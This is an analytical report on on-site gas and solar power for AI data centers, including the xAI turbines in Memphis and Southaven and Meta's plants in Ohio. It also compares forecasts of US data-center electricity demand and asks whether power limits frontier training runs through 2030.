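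The solar figure is the cost per kilowatt of steady power. If panels average 25 percent of their maximum output, a 1 GW site needs 4 GW of them, plus batteries to store about 16 of the 24 gigawatt-hours it uses each day for the hours without sun. At assumed prices of $1,100 per kilowatt of panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour of batteries, that costs $8.4 billion, more than four times as much as gas turbines. The panels would cover roughly 24,000 acres and could still fall short in a cloudy week. Solar makes more sense as a way to save fuel at a site that also has gas. *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market* (Allsup, 2026) reports that renewables developers see interest slowly returning.

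Companies mostly buy whatever generating equipment arrives soonest. Pandey and colleagues found that suppliers with room for new orders tend to win deals regardless of most other specifications. Some developers buy used turbines, which can arrive in under a year, or turbines built around old Boeing 747 engines. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product.

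### Spare generators for a 1 GW site

The American grid delivers power about 99.93 percent of the time, because thousands of plants can cover for one that fails. An off-grid site has to buy its own spare generators, and it needs more spare capacity relative to its demand if its generators are large.

The table shows how many spare generators a 1 GW site needs to have full power at least 99.9 percent of the time, assuming each generator is out of service 5 percent of the time and outages are independent.

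| Unit size | Units needed for 1 GW | Spares | Total installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 200 | 22 | 1,110 MW |
| 30 MW | 34 | 7 | 1,230 MW |
| 50 MW | 20 | 6 | 1,300 MW |
| 250 MW | 4 | 3 | 1,750 MW |
| 500 MW | 2 | 2 | 2,000 MW |

A site that runs on two 500 MW turbines loses half its power if one fails, so it needs two spares and has to buy twice the capacity it uses. With 5 MW engines, it needs 11 percent extra capacity. This is close to the 10 to 17 percent margin that Pandey and colleagues attribute to redundancy at VoltaGrid's plant for the Stargate Frontier campus in Texas, which uses hundreds of small engines. But maintaining hundreds of engines takes a lot of staff. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant made of 5 MW units would need almost 40 minor services a week.

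The calculation leaves out failures that stop every unit at once, such as a break in the gas pipeline. Spare generators don't help with those, but a second fuel supply or a grid connection would.

A site that only trains models could do without spare turbines. With 34 turbines of 30 MW each, it would have about 95 percent of its power on average, and could slow its chips by a few percent when one turbine stopped. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI data centers target only 99 percent uptime and have no backup generators. Training sites without spare turbines still usually need batteries, because gas generators can't keep up with sudden swings in a training run's power demand.

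### Cost per megawatt-hour and the value of time

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. This rough comparison assumes the 30 MW turbines above at $1,850 per kilowatt with seven spares, gas at $4 per million BTU, a 10 percent cost of capital and a site that runs at full power all year. A combined-cycle plant uses about 6.5 million BTU of gas per megawatt-hour and is at least 50 percent more efficient than a simple turbine, so the turbines would use about 9.75 million BTU. The grid column uses the tariff example's assumed prices of $50 per megawatt-hour for energy and $10 a month per kilowatt for wires.

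| Cost per MWh | Turbines paid off over 15 years | Turbines paid off over 3 years | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel or energy | $39 | $39 | $50 |
| Turbines or wires | $34 | $104 | $14 |
| Operation | $10 | $10 | None |
| Total | $83 | $153 | $64 |

A 1 GW site that ran on its own turbines for 15 years would pay about $170 million a year more than it would for grid power. If it used them as a three-year bridge to a grid connection and then got nothing for them, the extra cost would be about $780 million a year. The true cost of a bridge should be lower, since the company can keep the turbines as backup or sell them.

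The value of opening earlier is much larger. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data center brings in $10 to 12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt. This is consistent with Microsoft's agreement to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt. Most of the revenue pays for chips and buildings, but even if only a tenth were profit, a 1 GW site would make about $1.2 billion in profit a year, more than the extra cost of the three-year bridge. The case for the bridge is weaker for a company that could open on the grid a few months later, or that has chips it can use elsewhere.

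### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI made on-site power popular. In June 2024 it began bringing truck-mounted gas generators to its first Memphis data center, and the first chips were running by early September. It rented many of its turbines instead of buying them, which avoided the wait for delivery.

The Colossus 2 turbines stand in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators had allowed portable equipment to run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026 they had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Neighbors complained of a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall did little to reduce.

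The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. The turbines allegedly emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A federal judge refused in October (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026)).

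On October 30, the company's own motion to dismiss also failed when Judge Debra Brown held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, but the ruling weakens the argument that turbines on trailers can avoid permits.

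SpaceX has said it will remove the 69 turbines by July 2027 and is building a permanent 1.2 GW gas plant (Darth Sahara (2026), in *SpaceX оставит спорные газовые турбины ещё на год*). Mississippi regulators upheld the air permit for its 41 turbines. If the company loses in court before the permanent plant is ready, it might have to shut down much of the data center's supply.

Grid supply has since begun to catch up. In August, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved a request for more than 100 MW. On November 29, Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power." *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that TVA had not confirmed that figure. On December 1, *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the site had connected.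 A link of nearly 1 GW and the permanent plant would together cover the roughly 1.7 GW that Colossus 2 needs at its current size, so the site would use both grid and on-site power.

The turbines let xAI run its first Colossus 2 cluster in October 2025, more than a year before the large TVA link. They also brought a lawsuit, hostility from neighbors, and the expense of a very large battery. A July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks at the Memphis site (Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*). If they match the model Meta uses in Ohio, they store about 2.8 gigawatt-hours, which would run a 1 GW site for less than three hours.

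### Meta's off-grid plants in Ohio

Meta took a more conventional approach near Columbus, where the AEP Ohio moratorium blocked new grid connections until July 2025. The gas company Williams is building two 200 MW plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, to power Meta's campus in New Albany. Meta designed the campus never to connect to PJM's grid, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A 2025 Ohio law lets the state approve on-site plants like these within 45 days, without a public hearing.

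Socrates South is an example of developers trading efficiency for speed. The plant has 15 turbines of three different models and 15 gas engines, which together can produce up to about 306 MW, about 50% more than the campus needs. If a turbine stops, the engines can start quickly to cover the gap. A mixed fleet needs different parts and service schedules, so Pandey and colleagues conclude that Williams cared more about opening soon than about easy maintenance.

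In June, Thomas expected both plants to be in service by the third quarter of 2026, but in November Cleanview still listed Socrates North as under construction. So a favorable permitting law does not guarantee that a plant opens on time.

Meta may use the grid at its other Ohio site, in Bowling Green. Williams is building a 350 MW off-grid plant there, but the plant is a few hundred feet from a large substation. Meta has also told local officials that it will pay for new substations and transmission lines.

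### Announced, ordered and built

Announcements have grown much faster than construction. In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 56 GW of planned on-site power at 46 American data centers. The June edition counted about 90 GW, and by November Cleanview's tracker listed about 127 GW. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, found 189 GW of gas plants planned for on-site use in the first half of the year. Jenny Martos, who wrote its report, said it is "nearly impossible nowadays to guess what is a pie in the sky ..." (Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026)).

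In June, about a third of the 90 GW had permits but was not under construction, and 60 percent was only announced or in early planning. A permit is weak evidence that a developer has bought anything.

Orders are harder to count because many are private. Seven of the largest reported by mid-2026 add up to about 15 GW, including 4 GW of Caterpillar engines for a campus in Utah, up to 2.8 GW of fuel cells for Oracle and 2.3 GW of VoltaGrid systems. Some of this capacity may never be delivered, since the Utah campus had no tenant in June and the Oracle figure is an upper limit.

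Data center developers had about 2 GW of their own generating capacity operating in June, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites. By October, according to Thomas (2026) in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled from 1.1 GW. In November, generators from the five largest makers alone accounted for 2.7 GW in operation and 4.3 GW under construction. Developers had therefore built or started building at least 7 GW, about 6 percent of what they had announced.

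These counts probably overstate how much computing on-site power supports, because they include spare generators. The Socrates South plant, for example, is counted as 306 MW but supplies 200 MW.

### Permits, pipelines and neighbors

Many developers are still waiting for air permits. Pandey and colleagues report that getting one can take a year or more even in Texas, which is faster than most states. Under Nebius's contract with Microsoft, seven of nine computing deliveries depended on a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey that was due in 2026. After struggling to get a permit for the plant, Nebius signed a deal in May for 328 MW of fuel cells, which Thomas thinks will probably go to the same site. Fuel cells are easier to permit than turbines because they pollute the air much less, but they cost about twice as much.

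A developer that generates power on site to avoid waiting for a power line may still have to wait for a gas pipeline. At the efficiency assumed above, a 1 GW plant burns roughly 225 million cubic feet of gas a day, more than a small local pipeline can carry. New Mexico blocked a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a Stargate site with a planned 2.45 GW on-site plant, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 target.

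Local opposition affects what developers build and sometimes whether they build at all. Oracle and its partner replaced Jupiter's planned turbines with fuel cells partly because residents objected to the pollution. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that voters in several parts of the country rejected data center projects on November 3, 2026, and that Musk had just announced two more in Southaven. Opposition therefore does not always stop a company that already has a site.

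Equipment makers have been cautious about expanding because they lost money in earlier booms. Four Western firms make most of the blades and vanes for gas turbines, and they also supply jet engine makers. However, the shortage has eased for some equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in June 2026 that newer suppliers had overcome the limits on turbine supply far more easily than many had feared.

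### Will on-site power serve most new data centers?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that on-site power will serve well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Goldman Sachs estimated in November 2025 that on-site power could meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data center demand through 2030 (CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026)).

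SemiAnalysis forecasts the share of new sites that will use on-site power in each year from 2028, while Goldman's forecast covers all growth through 2030, including years when most sites still connect to the grid. If new data center capacity grows steadily from SemiAnalysis's 21 GW in 2026 to its 84 GW in 2030, and on-site power supplies 10 percent of it in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and half in each later year, the on-site share for the whole period is about 43 percent. That is above Goldman's range, but closer to it than SemiAnalysis's headline figure.

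SemiAnalysis's forecast would require construction to speed up quickly. Under the same steady growth, developers would add about 42 GW of data centers in 2028, so on-site plants would have to serve at least 21 GW that year alone. Thomas expects a total of only 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. The seven large orders total 15 GW, which would not cover that 21 GW either. A developer who orders a turbine at the end of 2026 may not get it until late 2029.

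SemiAnalysis also expects the market for on-site equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of gas turbines a year, and Siemens Energy more than 30 GW by 2028 to 2030. Their combined output would be about 54 GW a year, but much of it will go to utilities around the world. Engines and fuel cells would have to supply a large part of the remaining on-site demand.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the on-site market, but Goldman made its estimate before most of the projects were announced, and operating capacity grew faster in 2026 than Thomas had expected. The evidence so far fits a share of a quarter to a third better than a majority by 2028. A majority becomes more likely if utilities keep postponing connection dates, because developers with a site and a tenant have few other ways to open on time.

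## Why do forecasts of AI electricity demand disagree?

Forecasters disagree about on-site power partly because they disagree about how much power data centers will need in total. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 GW to data centers worldwide by 2030, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is far less than SemiAnalysis's forecast implies for the United States alone.

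Forecasts of total demand also differ. American data centers used about 192 TWh in 2024, and recent forecasts for 2030 range from 380 TWh, about twice that amount, to 843 TWh, more than four times as much.

### Four ways to forecast demand

One method forecasts demand from chip sales. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory use market researchers' estimates of how many servers and AI chips companies ship to the United States. They assume that an AI server lasts five years, multiply the number of each type in use by its average power draw, and add the electricity used by storage, networking and cooling. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity.

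A server's average power depends on how busy it is. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 a server answering users' requests is busy 20 percent of the time and draws 20 percent of its rated power when idle. If it draws its full rated power when busy, it averages 36 percent of the rating (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). A training server that is busy 80 percent of the time averages 84 percent. The same 10-kilowatt server would therefore average 3.6 kilowatts answering requests and 8.4 kilowatts training.

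EPRI instead counts data center projects, sorting them by how far along they are and assuming a completion rate for each stage (*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, 2026). The low scenario includes most sites under construction and 25 percent of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes all sites under construction, 75 percent of advanced plans and 10 percent of early ones. The high scenario includes everything under construction or in advanced planning and 30 percent of early plans.

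Suppose developers have 10 GW under construction, 20 GW in advanced planning and 40 GW in early planning. Applying EPRI's rates gives at most 15 GW in the low scenario, 29 GW in the medium one and 42 GW in the high one. Nationally, the scenarios range from 380 to 790 TWh in 2030.

Other forecasters add up what utilities expect. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), from the consulting firm Grid Strategies, totals the forecasts that 66 utilities and grid operators file with FERC and finds 166 GW of growth in summer peak demand between 2025 and 2030. It attributes about 90 GW of this growth to data centers, 30 GW to factories and 10 GW to oil, gas and mining. The rest comes from sources such as electric heating and vehicles. The split took some judgment, because many utilities do not report it.

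A fourth method extrapolates the growth of AI itself, as EPRI did for single training runs. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, extrapolates AI investment, then uses falling chip prices to estimate how many chips the money will buy and gains in energy efficiency to estimate how much power they will need. In its most aggressive scenario, American generative AI's power demand grows from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030. Its other scenarios assume that the investment boom lasts only five years, like the spread of the personal computer, or two years, like the dot-com boom.

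Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues check a building-by-building count of data centers against a forecast of chip demand. Their figures of 21 GW for 2026 and 84 GW for 2030 are almost certainly yearly additions, because they also expect 50 GW a year of on-site equipment sales, which a running total of 84 GW could not support.

S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* has a base forecast of 728 TWh for American data centers in 2030. The IEA expects the world's data centers to use 950 TWh that year, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need 50 GW by 2028. Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028* reports the range for 2028 from Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition.

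| Forecast | Published | Region | Scope | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, earlier edition | December 2024 | United States | All data centers | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | United States | All data centers | 521–843 TWh in 2030 |
| EPRI | February 2026 | United States | All data centers | 380–790 TWh in 2030 |
| S&P Global | 2026 edition | United States | All data centers | 728 TWh in 2030 |
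| IEA | April 2026 | World | All data centers | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| NERC | January 2026 | North America | All customers | Summer peak 224 GW higher in ten years |
| Wilson and colleagues | November 2025 | United States | All customers | Summer peak 166 GW higher in 2030 than in 2025 |
| CSIS | Early 2025 | United States | Generative AI | 84 GW in 2030 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | United States | AI | 50 GW in 2028 |
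| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | June 2026 | United States | All data centers | 21 GW added in 2026, 84 GW added in 2030 |

### Converting between TWh and GW

Half of these forecasts are in terawatt-hours and half are in gigawatts, so comparing them requires assuming how much of their capacity data centers use. For example, 649 TWh in a year is an average draw of 74 GW (649 ÷ 8.76). Grid connections must total more than that because sites keep spare equipment and rarely run at full power.

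Smith and colleagues estimate 148 GW by assuming that data centers use 50 percent of their connection capacity on average. At 60 to 80 percent, the range Epoch AI uses for a facility's own capacity, the estimate would be 93 to 123 GW. The assumed utilization alone can therefore change the estimate by 55 GW, or two and a half times the average draw of all American data centers in 2024.

Anthropic's estimate of 50 GW equals 263 TWh a year at 60 percent utilization and 350 TWh at 80 percent. Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to use 464 TWh in 2028, and AI servers to account for 55 percent of data center use by 2030, not counting their cooling. Anthropic's estimate fits theirs fairly well at 60 percent utilization but looks high at 80 percent.

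SemiAnalysis's forecast is far above the others. If annual additions grow by the same percentage each year, from 21 GW to 84 GW, they total about 236 GW over the five years through 2030. Sites that open in 2030 would run for only part of that year, but the 152 GW added before then would use about 800 TWh a year at 60 percent utilization, more than Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to use in 2030.

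### What the forecasters count differently

Some forecasts start from different estimates of current demand. S&P Global puts American data centers at 366 TWh in 2025, while Smith and colleagues' figures imply about 234 TWh. S&P Global's total for 2030 is 79 TWh higher, but it forecasts less growth over the five years, 362 TWh compared with 415 TWh. Smith and colleagues leave out cryptocurrency mining, which raises the starting figure in forecasts that include it.

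Forecasters who use similar methods can still get very different results. The IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States was about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, and think the gap between the two forecasts shows how much the results depend on assumptions about chip and server shipments. Those assumptions change often. Market researchers have cut some forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their revenue forecasts, because buyers are choosing fewer, more powerful chips.

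How busy servers are and how much power they draw when idle affect forecast demand more than a moderate change in the number of servers. Smith and colleagues found that 15 percent fewer AI chips would lower the 2030 total from 649 to 578 TWh, and a server life of four years instead of five would lower it to 590 TWh. But if servers that answer requests were busy 30 percent of the time and drew 30 percent of their rated power when idle, the total would rise to 782 TWh with the same number of servers. There is little measured data on how busy these servers are or how much power they draw when idle. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50 percent of the rating, while a hardware architect at a chip company confirmed 20 percent.

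Forecasts for AI alone cover part of the demand that other forecasts include. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25 percent of the electricity data centers use today. Utilities have to supply the whole data center whatever its computers are doing, and according to Wilson and colleagues, no public utility forecast tracks AI separately.

Utility forecasts also depend on how much of the requested power the utility expects the customer to use. A customer's load factor is its average demand divided by its peak demand. Dominion measured a load factor of 82 percent for large data centers in Virginia in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80 percent, but the combined utility forecasts imply 96 percent for all new demand. Growth outside peak hours explains part of the difference, but Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities assume large customers will run at close to 100 percent, an assumption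 they call unrealistic.

Project delays add more uncertainty. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60 percent of data center projects would not be finished within the one to two years that companies hope for. Such a delay can remove a site from a 2028 forecast without changing the 2032 forecast. Wilson and Meyer (2025) point out in *Forecasting for Large Loads* that utilities also have little history to learn from, because many of these facilities are of a new type.

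Forecasting methods treat chip efficiency differently. In the CSIS model, more efficient chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing, while in a chip count they mostly increase the work the servers do, since buyers still install and run the chips. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025. People used AI more, and some newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

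### Forecasts that already include delays

The IEA forecast in *Energy demand from AI* (2025) that data centers would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, and a year later its forecast is 950 TWh. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow another 75 percent in 2026. The IEA barely changed its forecast despite this spending because shortages limit how fast companies can build working data centers. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists grid connections, transmission lines, transformers, gas turbines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks.

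A forecast that already accounts for delays in supplying power cannot show that power is no constraint, even if it proves accurate. Suppose companies want 100 GW of new data centers by 2030, but utilities and equipment makers can deliver only 60 GW. A forecaster who accounts for the delays will publish 60 GW. If 60 GW then opens on time, the forecast will be correct, but companies will still have 40 GW less than they wanted.

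Smith and colleagues did not model limits on grid power, supply chains or regulation, because they thought quantifying them would require speculation. Their figure of 649 TWh is therefore closer to what companies want than to what utilities can deliver. Wilson and colleagues say most utility forecasts also leave out shortages of power plants and transmission lines. EPRI's completion rates could reflect some of these limits, since a project may fail for lack of power or for lack of a customer.

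Even forecasts of chip shipments may already reflect some delays in getting power. A cloud company that cannot find a site with power may order fewer chips, and market researchers would then lower their shipment forecasts.

To measure how much limits on power hold back AI, a forecaster would have to run the same model with and without them. The gap between Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh and the IEA's 430 TWh for the United States doesn't measure this, because the IEA's figure is more than a year older and is based on different shipment estimates.

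### How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of electricity use have been fairly accurate over short periods. Data centers worldwide used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, in line with the IEA's projection. Berkeley Lab now estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the range it published that December. Its new central estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is near the middle of its earlier range for that year.

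These are easy tests because most of the servers running in 2025 were already in place or on order when the IEA made its forecast. Market researchers can see chip orders only six months to two years ahead, so forecasts for 2030 rest on much less evidence.

Utilities' forecasts of peak demand have a worse record. In Texas, the summer 2026 peak rose by only about a fifth as much as the utilities' figures implied. Bloomberg's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) reports that other regions also lowered their forecasts for that summer because data centers and other large customers were connecting more slowly than planners had expected. NERC still expected demand to be 11 GW higher than a year earlier, but the 166 GW of growth forecast for 2025 to 2030 requires an average of 33 GW a year.

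For the utilities' forecasts to be right, growth would probably have to speed up sharply after 2027. Their combined forecasts have electricity use growing by 32 percent from 2025 to 2030, or 5.7 percent a year. *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the EIA expects U.S. generation to grow 2.7 percent in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027. If the EIA is right, electricity use would have to grow by about 8.3 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' total, close to the 8.5 percent a year of the 1950s, when households were buying their first large appliances.

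As with the Texas queue, the slow start could reflect either weak demand or slow connections.

### The case that the forecasts are too high

Skeptics point to an earlier boom, when the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020. Lovins (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that top officials believed the claim and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Berkeley Lab, challenged the claim. Data centers still used less than 5 percent of American electricity in 2024.

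Lovins, who co-founded RMI and has long argued for efficiency and renewable energy, thinks the same mistake is happening again. US electricity use fell in 2023 and rose by only 2 percent in 2024. Lovins argues that many forecasters extend the growth of a few places, such as northern Virginia, to the whole country. In Georgia, where data centers account for 80 percent of the projected growth in electricity sales to 2028, five technology companies challenged the projections in 2024. Their challenge is strong evidence because they had more reason to want extra power plants than to argue against them.

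The consulting firm London Economics has also argued that the forecasts are biased upward. Utilities have a reason to forecast high, since regulators let them earn a return on what they build. A utility that builds too little also risks blackouts and angry customers, while the cost of building too much falls largely on customers over decades.

Forecasters reply that they have repeatedly had to raise their figures. The utilities' five-year forecast for peak growth rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. In Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*, John Wilson of Grid Strategies recalls thinking the 2023 figure was "huge." EPRI's new range for 2030 is about 60 percent higher than its 2024 scenarios.

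EPRI raised its range mainly because developers announced and started many more projects, and the utilities' total grew along with their queues. If many of those projects are duplicates or have no tenant, the new forecasts could be less accurate than the old ones. Growth that has already happened is better evidence against the skeptics. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 14 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, and that growth sped up to 22 percent in 2025.

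The skeptics have a strong case that the utilities' totals are too high, as several other estimates also suggest. Their case against growth in AI demand itself is weaker, because that demand has kept growing since Lovins wrote in May 2025.

### Can chipmakers supply enough chips?

Data centers need chips as well as power, so chip supply gives an independent check on utilities' forecasts. Wilson and colleagues compared the 90 GW of new data center demand that utilities forecast with a 2024 projection by the investment bank TD Cowen, which used expected chip shipments to estimate 65 GW by 2030. Cleanview was tracking about 60 GW of projects due to open before 2029. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' forecast was probably about 25 GW too high.

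Smith and colleagues' newer forecast gives a similar result. They expect annual demand to grow by 415 TWh from 2025 to 2030, which is an average of 47 GW. At Dominion's load factor of 82 percent, that would add about 58 GW to peak demand.

Chipmakers could probably supply enough chips to use more than 90 GW. Smith and colleagues expect shipments of AI chips to the United States to grow from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. If shipments rise by the same number each year, they will total about 75 million from 2026 to 2030. At 1.5 kilowatts of facility power each, as for the H100, those chips would need about 110 GW. Newer chips draw more power, and at 3 kilowatts each the total would be 225 GW. Some of the chips would replace older ones at sites that already have power.

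This range is much higher than 58 GW because it measures how much power the chips could draw at once, while Smith and colleagues expect most of them to sit idle much of the time. Chip supply is therefore a reason to doubt the utilities' 90 GW only if servers stay that idle. It also depends on Smith and colleagues' assumption, made for lack of data, that every custom AI chip sold worldwide goes to the United States.

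SemiAnalysis's forecast is harder to reconcile with these numbers. Its 236 GW is above the top of the range, and the 19 million chips of 2030 would need only about 28 to 57 GW, compared with the 84 GW it expects that year. CSIS estimates that adding 39 GW for generative AI in 2030 would take 15 to 50 percent of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. At that rate, 84 GW would take between a third and all of TSMC's capacity. SemiAnalysis could still be right if TSMC expands quickly or AI companies outbid its other customers.

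In the next year or two, a shortage of chips could slow data center growth even where power is available. The market researchers whose shipment data Smith and colleagues used reported that the supply of finished silicon was limiting sales. The IEA expects the shortage of high-speed memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

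## How much could power slow frontier training runs through 2030?

A shortage of power slows AI training only if companies run out of power before they run out of chips or money. Analysts disagree about whether that is happening, though most agree that the American grid can't connect every large site on time.

### Can money buy power fast enough?

CSIS's 2025 paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It bases this on accredited capacity, which it calculates by discounting each power plant's maximum output using PJM's ratings. The maximum output of American plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but their accredited capacity has stagnated and may even have fallen, because wind and solar farms replaced coal plants.

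Utilities could manage with that while demand was flat, but each new gigawatt of data centers now needs another gigawatt of accredited capacity in the same region. CSIS expects a gas plant ordered in 2025 to open in 2030 or later. CSIS also reported that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned, so getting more chips had become a secondary concern.

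In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), Epoch AI took nearly the opposite view, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. AI companies can pay far more for electricity than other customers, and they have several ways to get it.

At the prices used earlier, a 1 GW on-site plant made of 30 MW turbines, including spares, costs about $2.3 billion, compared with about $15 billion for the servers it would run.

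SemiAnalysis agrees with CSIS that the grid lacks headroom, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to make up the shortfall. They report that developers mostly want their on-site plants running in 2027 or 2028, while grid connection dates often slip toward 2030. A company that builds its own plant also has more control over the schedule. Works in Progress disputes CSIS's starting point, arguing that the country has enough electricity for its data centers and that the hard part is getting it to them.

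The main disagreement is about whether developers can get power quickly by paying more. Some of CSIS's own evidence suggests they can. xAI rented generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant because it didn't want to wait. Training sites don't have to be near users, so developers are moving them to states with faster connections, including Louisiana and Mississippi. The power industry has also built quickly before, adding more than 220 GW of gas plants from 2001 to 2005.

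Money can't always shorten a permit review or a dispute over a pipeline route. CSIS's report of chips without power is the most direct evidence that power was the limit, but it describes early 2025. By mid-2026, market researchers were reporting that the supply of finished chips limited sales, which suggests chips had become at least as scarce as power.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

The best-known comparison of the limits is a 2024 report by Epoch AI, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030, measured in FLOP, or calculations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much.

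| Limit | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across linked campuses | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Communication delays between chips | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was likely to be possible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

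The estimate for a 2030 run starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing about 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times the compute, but its chips would be four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and training would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

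Epoch AI expected the largest single campus to have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. For a training run spread across linked campuses, it assumed that American AI data centers would reach 30 GW, that the largest company would have a third of that, and that the company would use 80 percent of its share for one run. The run would then have about 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW.

Capacity has since grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected US AI data center capacity to grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. By the end of 2025, AI data centers worldwide already had about 30 GW. If half of that was in the United States, the share Epoch AI assumed in a later forecast, US capacity had reached about 15 GW, or about half the expected growth in two years.

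On-site generation has also changed the estimate for single campuses. In 2024, Epoch AI thought campuses above about 3 GW would need grid power, because no planned power station seemed able to supply one directly by 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues now report that many leading developers are planning on-site plants of more than 5 GW in Texas, although only a few of those projects show signs of real development.

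Shorter training runs need more power to do the same computing. In the 2024 estimate, a 5 GW campus could match the trend only if the run lasted more than 300 days. EPRI now expects runs of about 200 days by 2030. Doing the same computing in 200 days instead of 300 would take 7.5 GW.

### Which campuses have slipped?

The clearest case of a power delay at a frontier campus is Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. A week later, SemiAnalysis estimated that the site would first receive power in 2029 (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*).

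The developers had planned two on-site gas plants and asked for each to be limited to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter review. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They received about 7,155 public comments and postponed their decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in late April and applied to use fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons.

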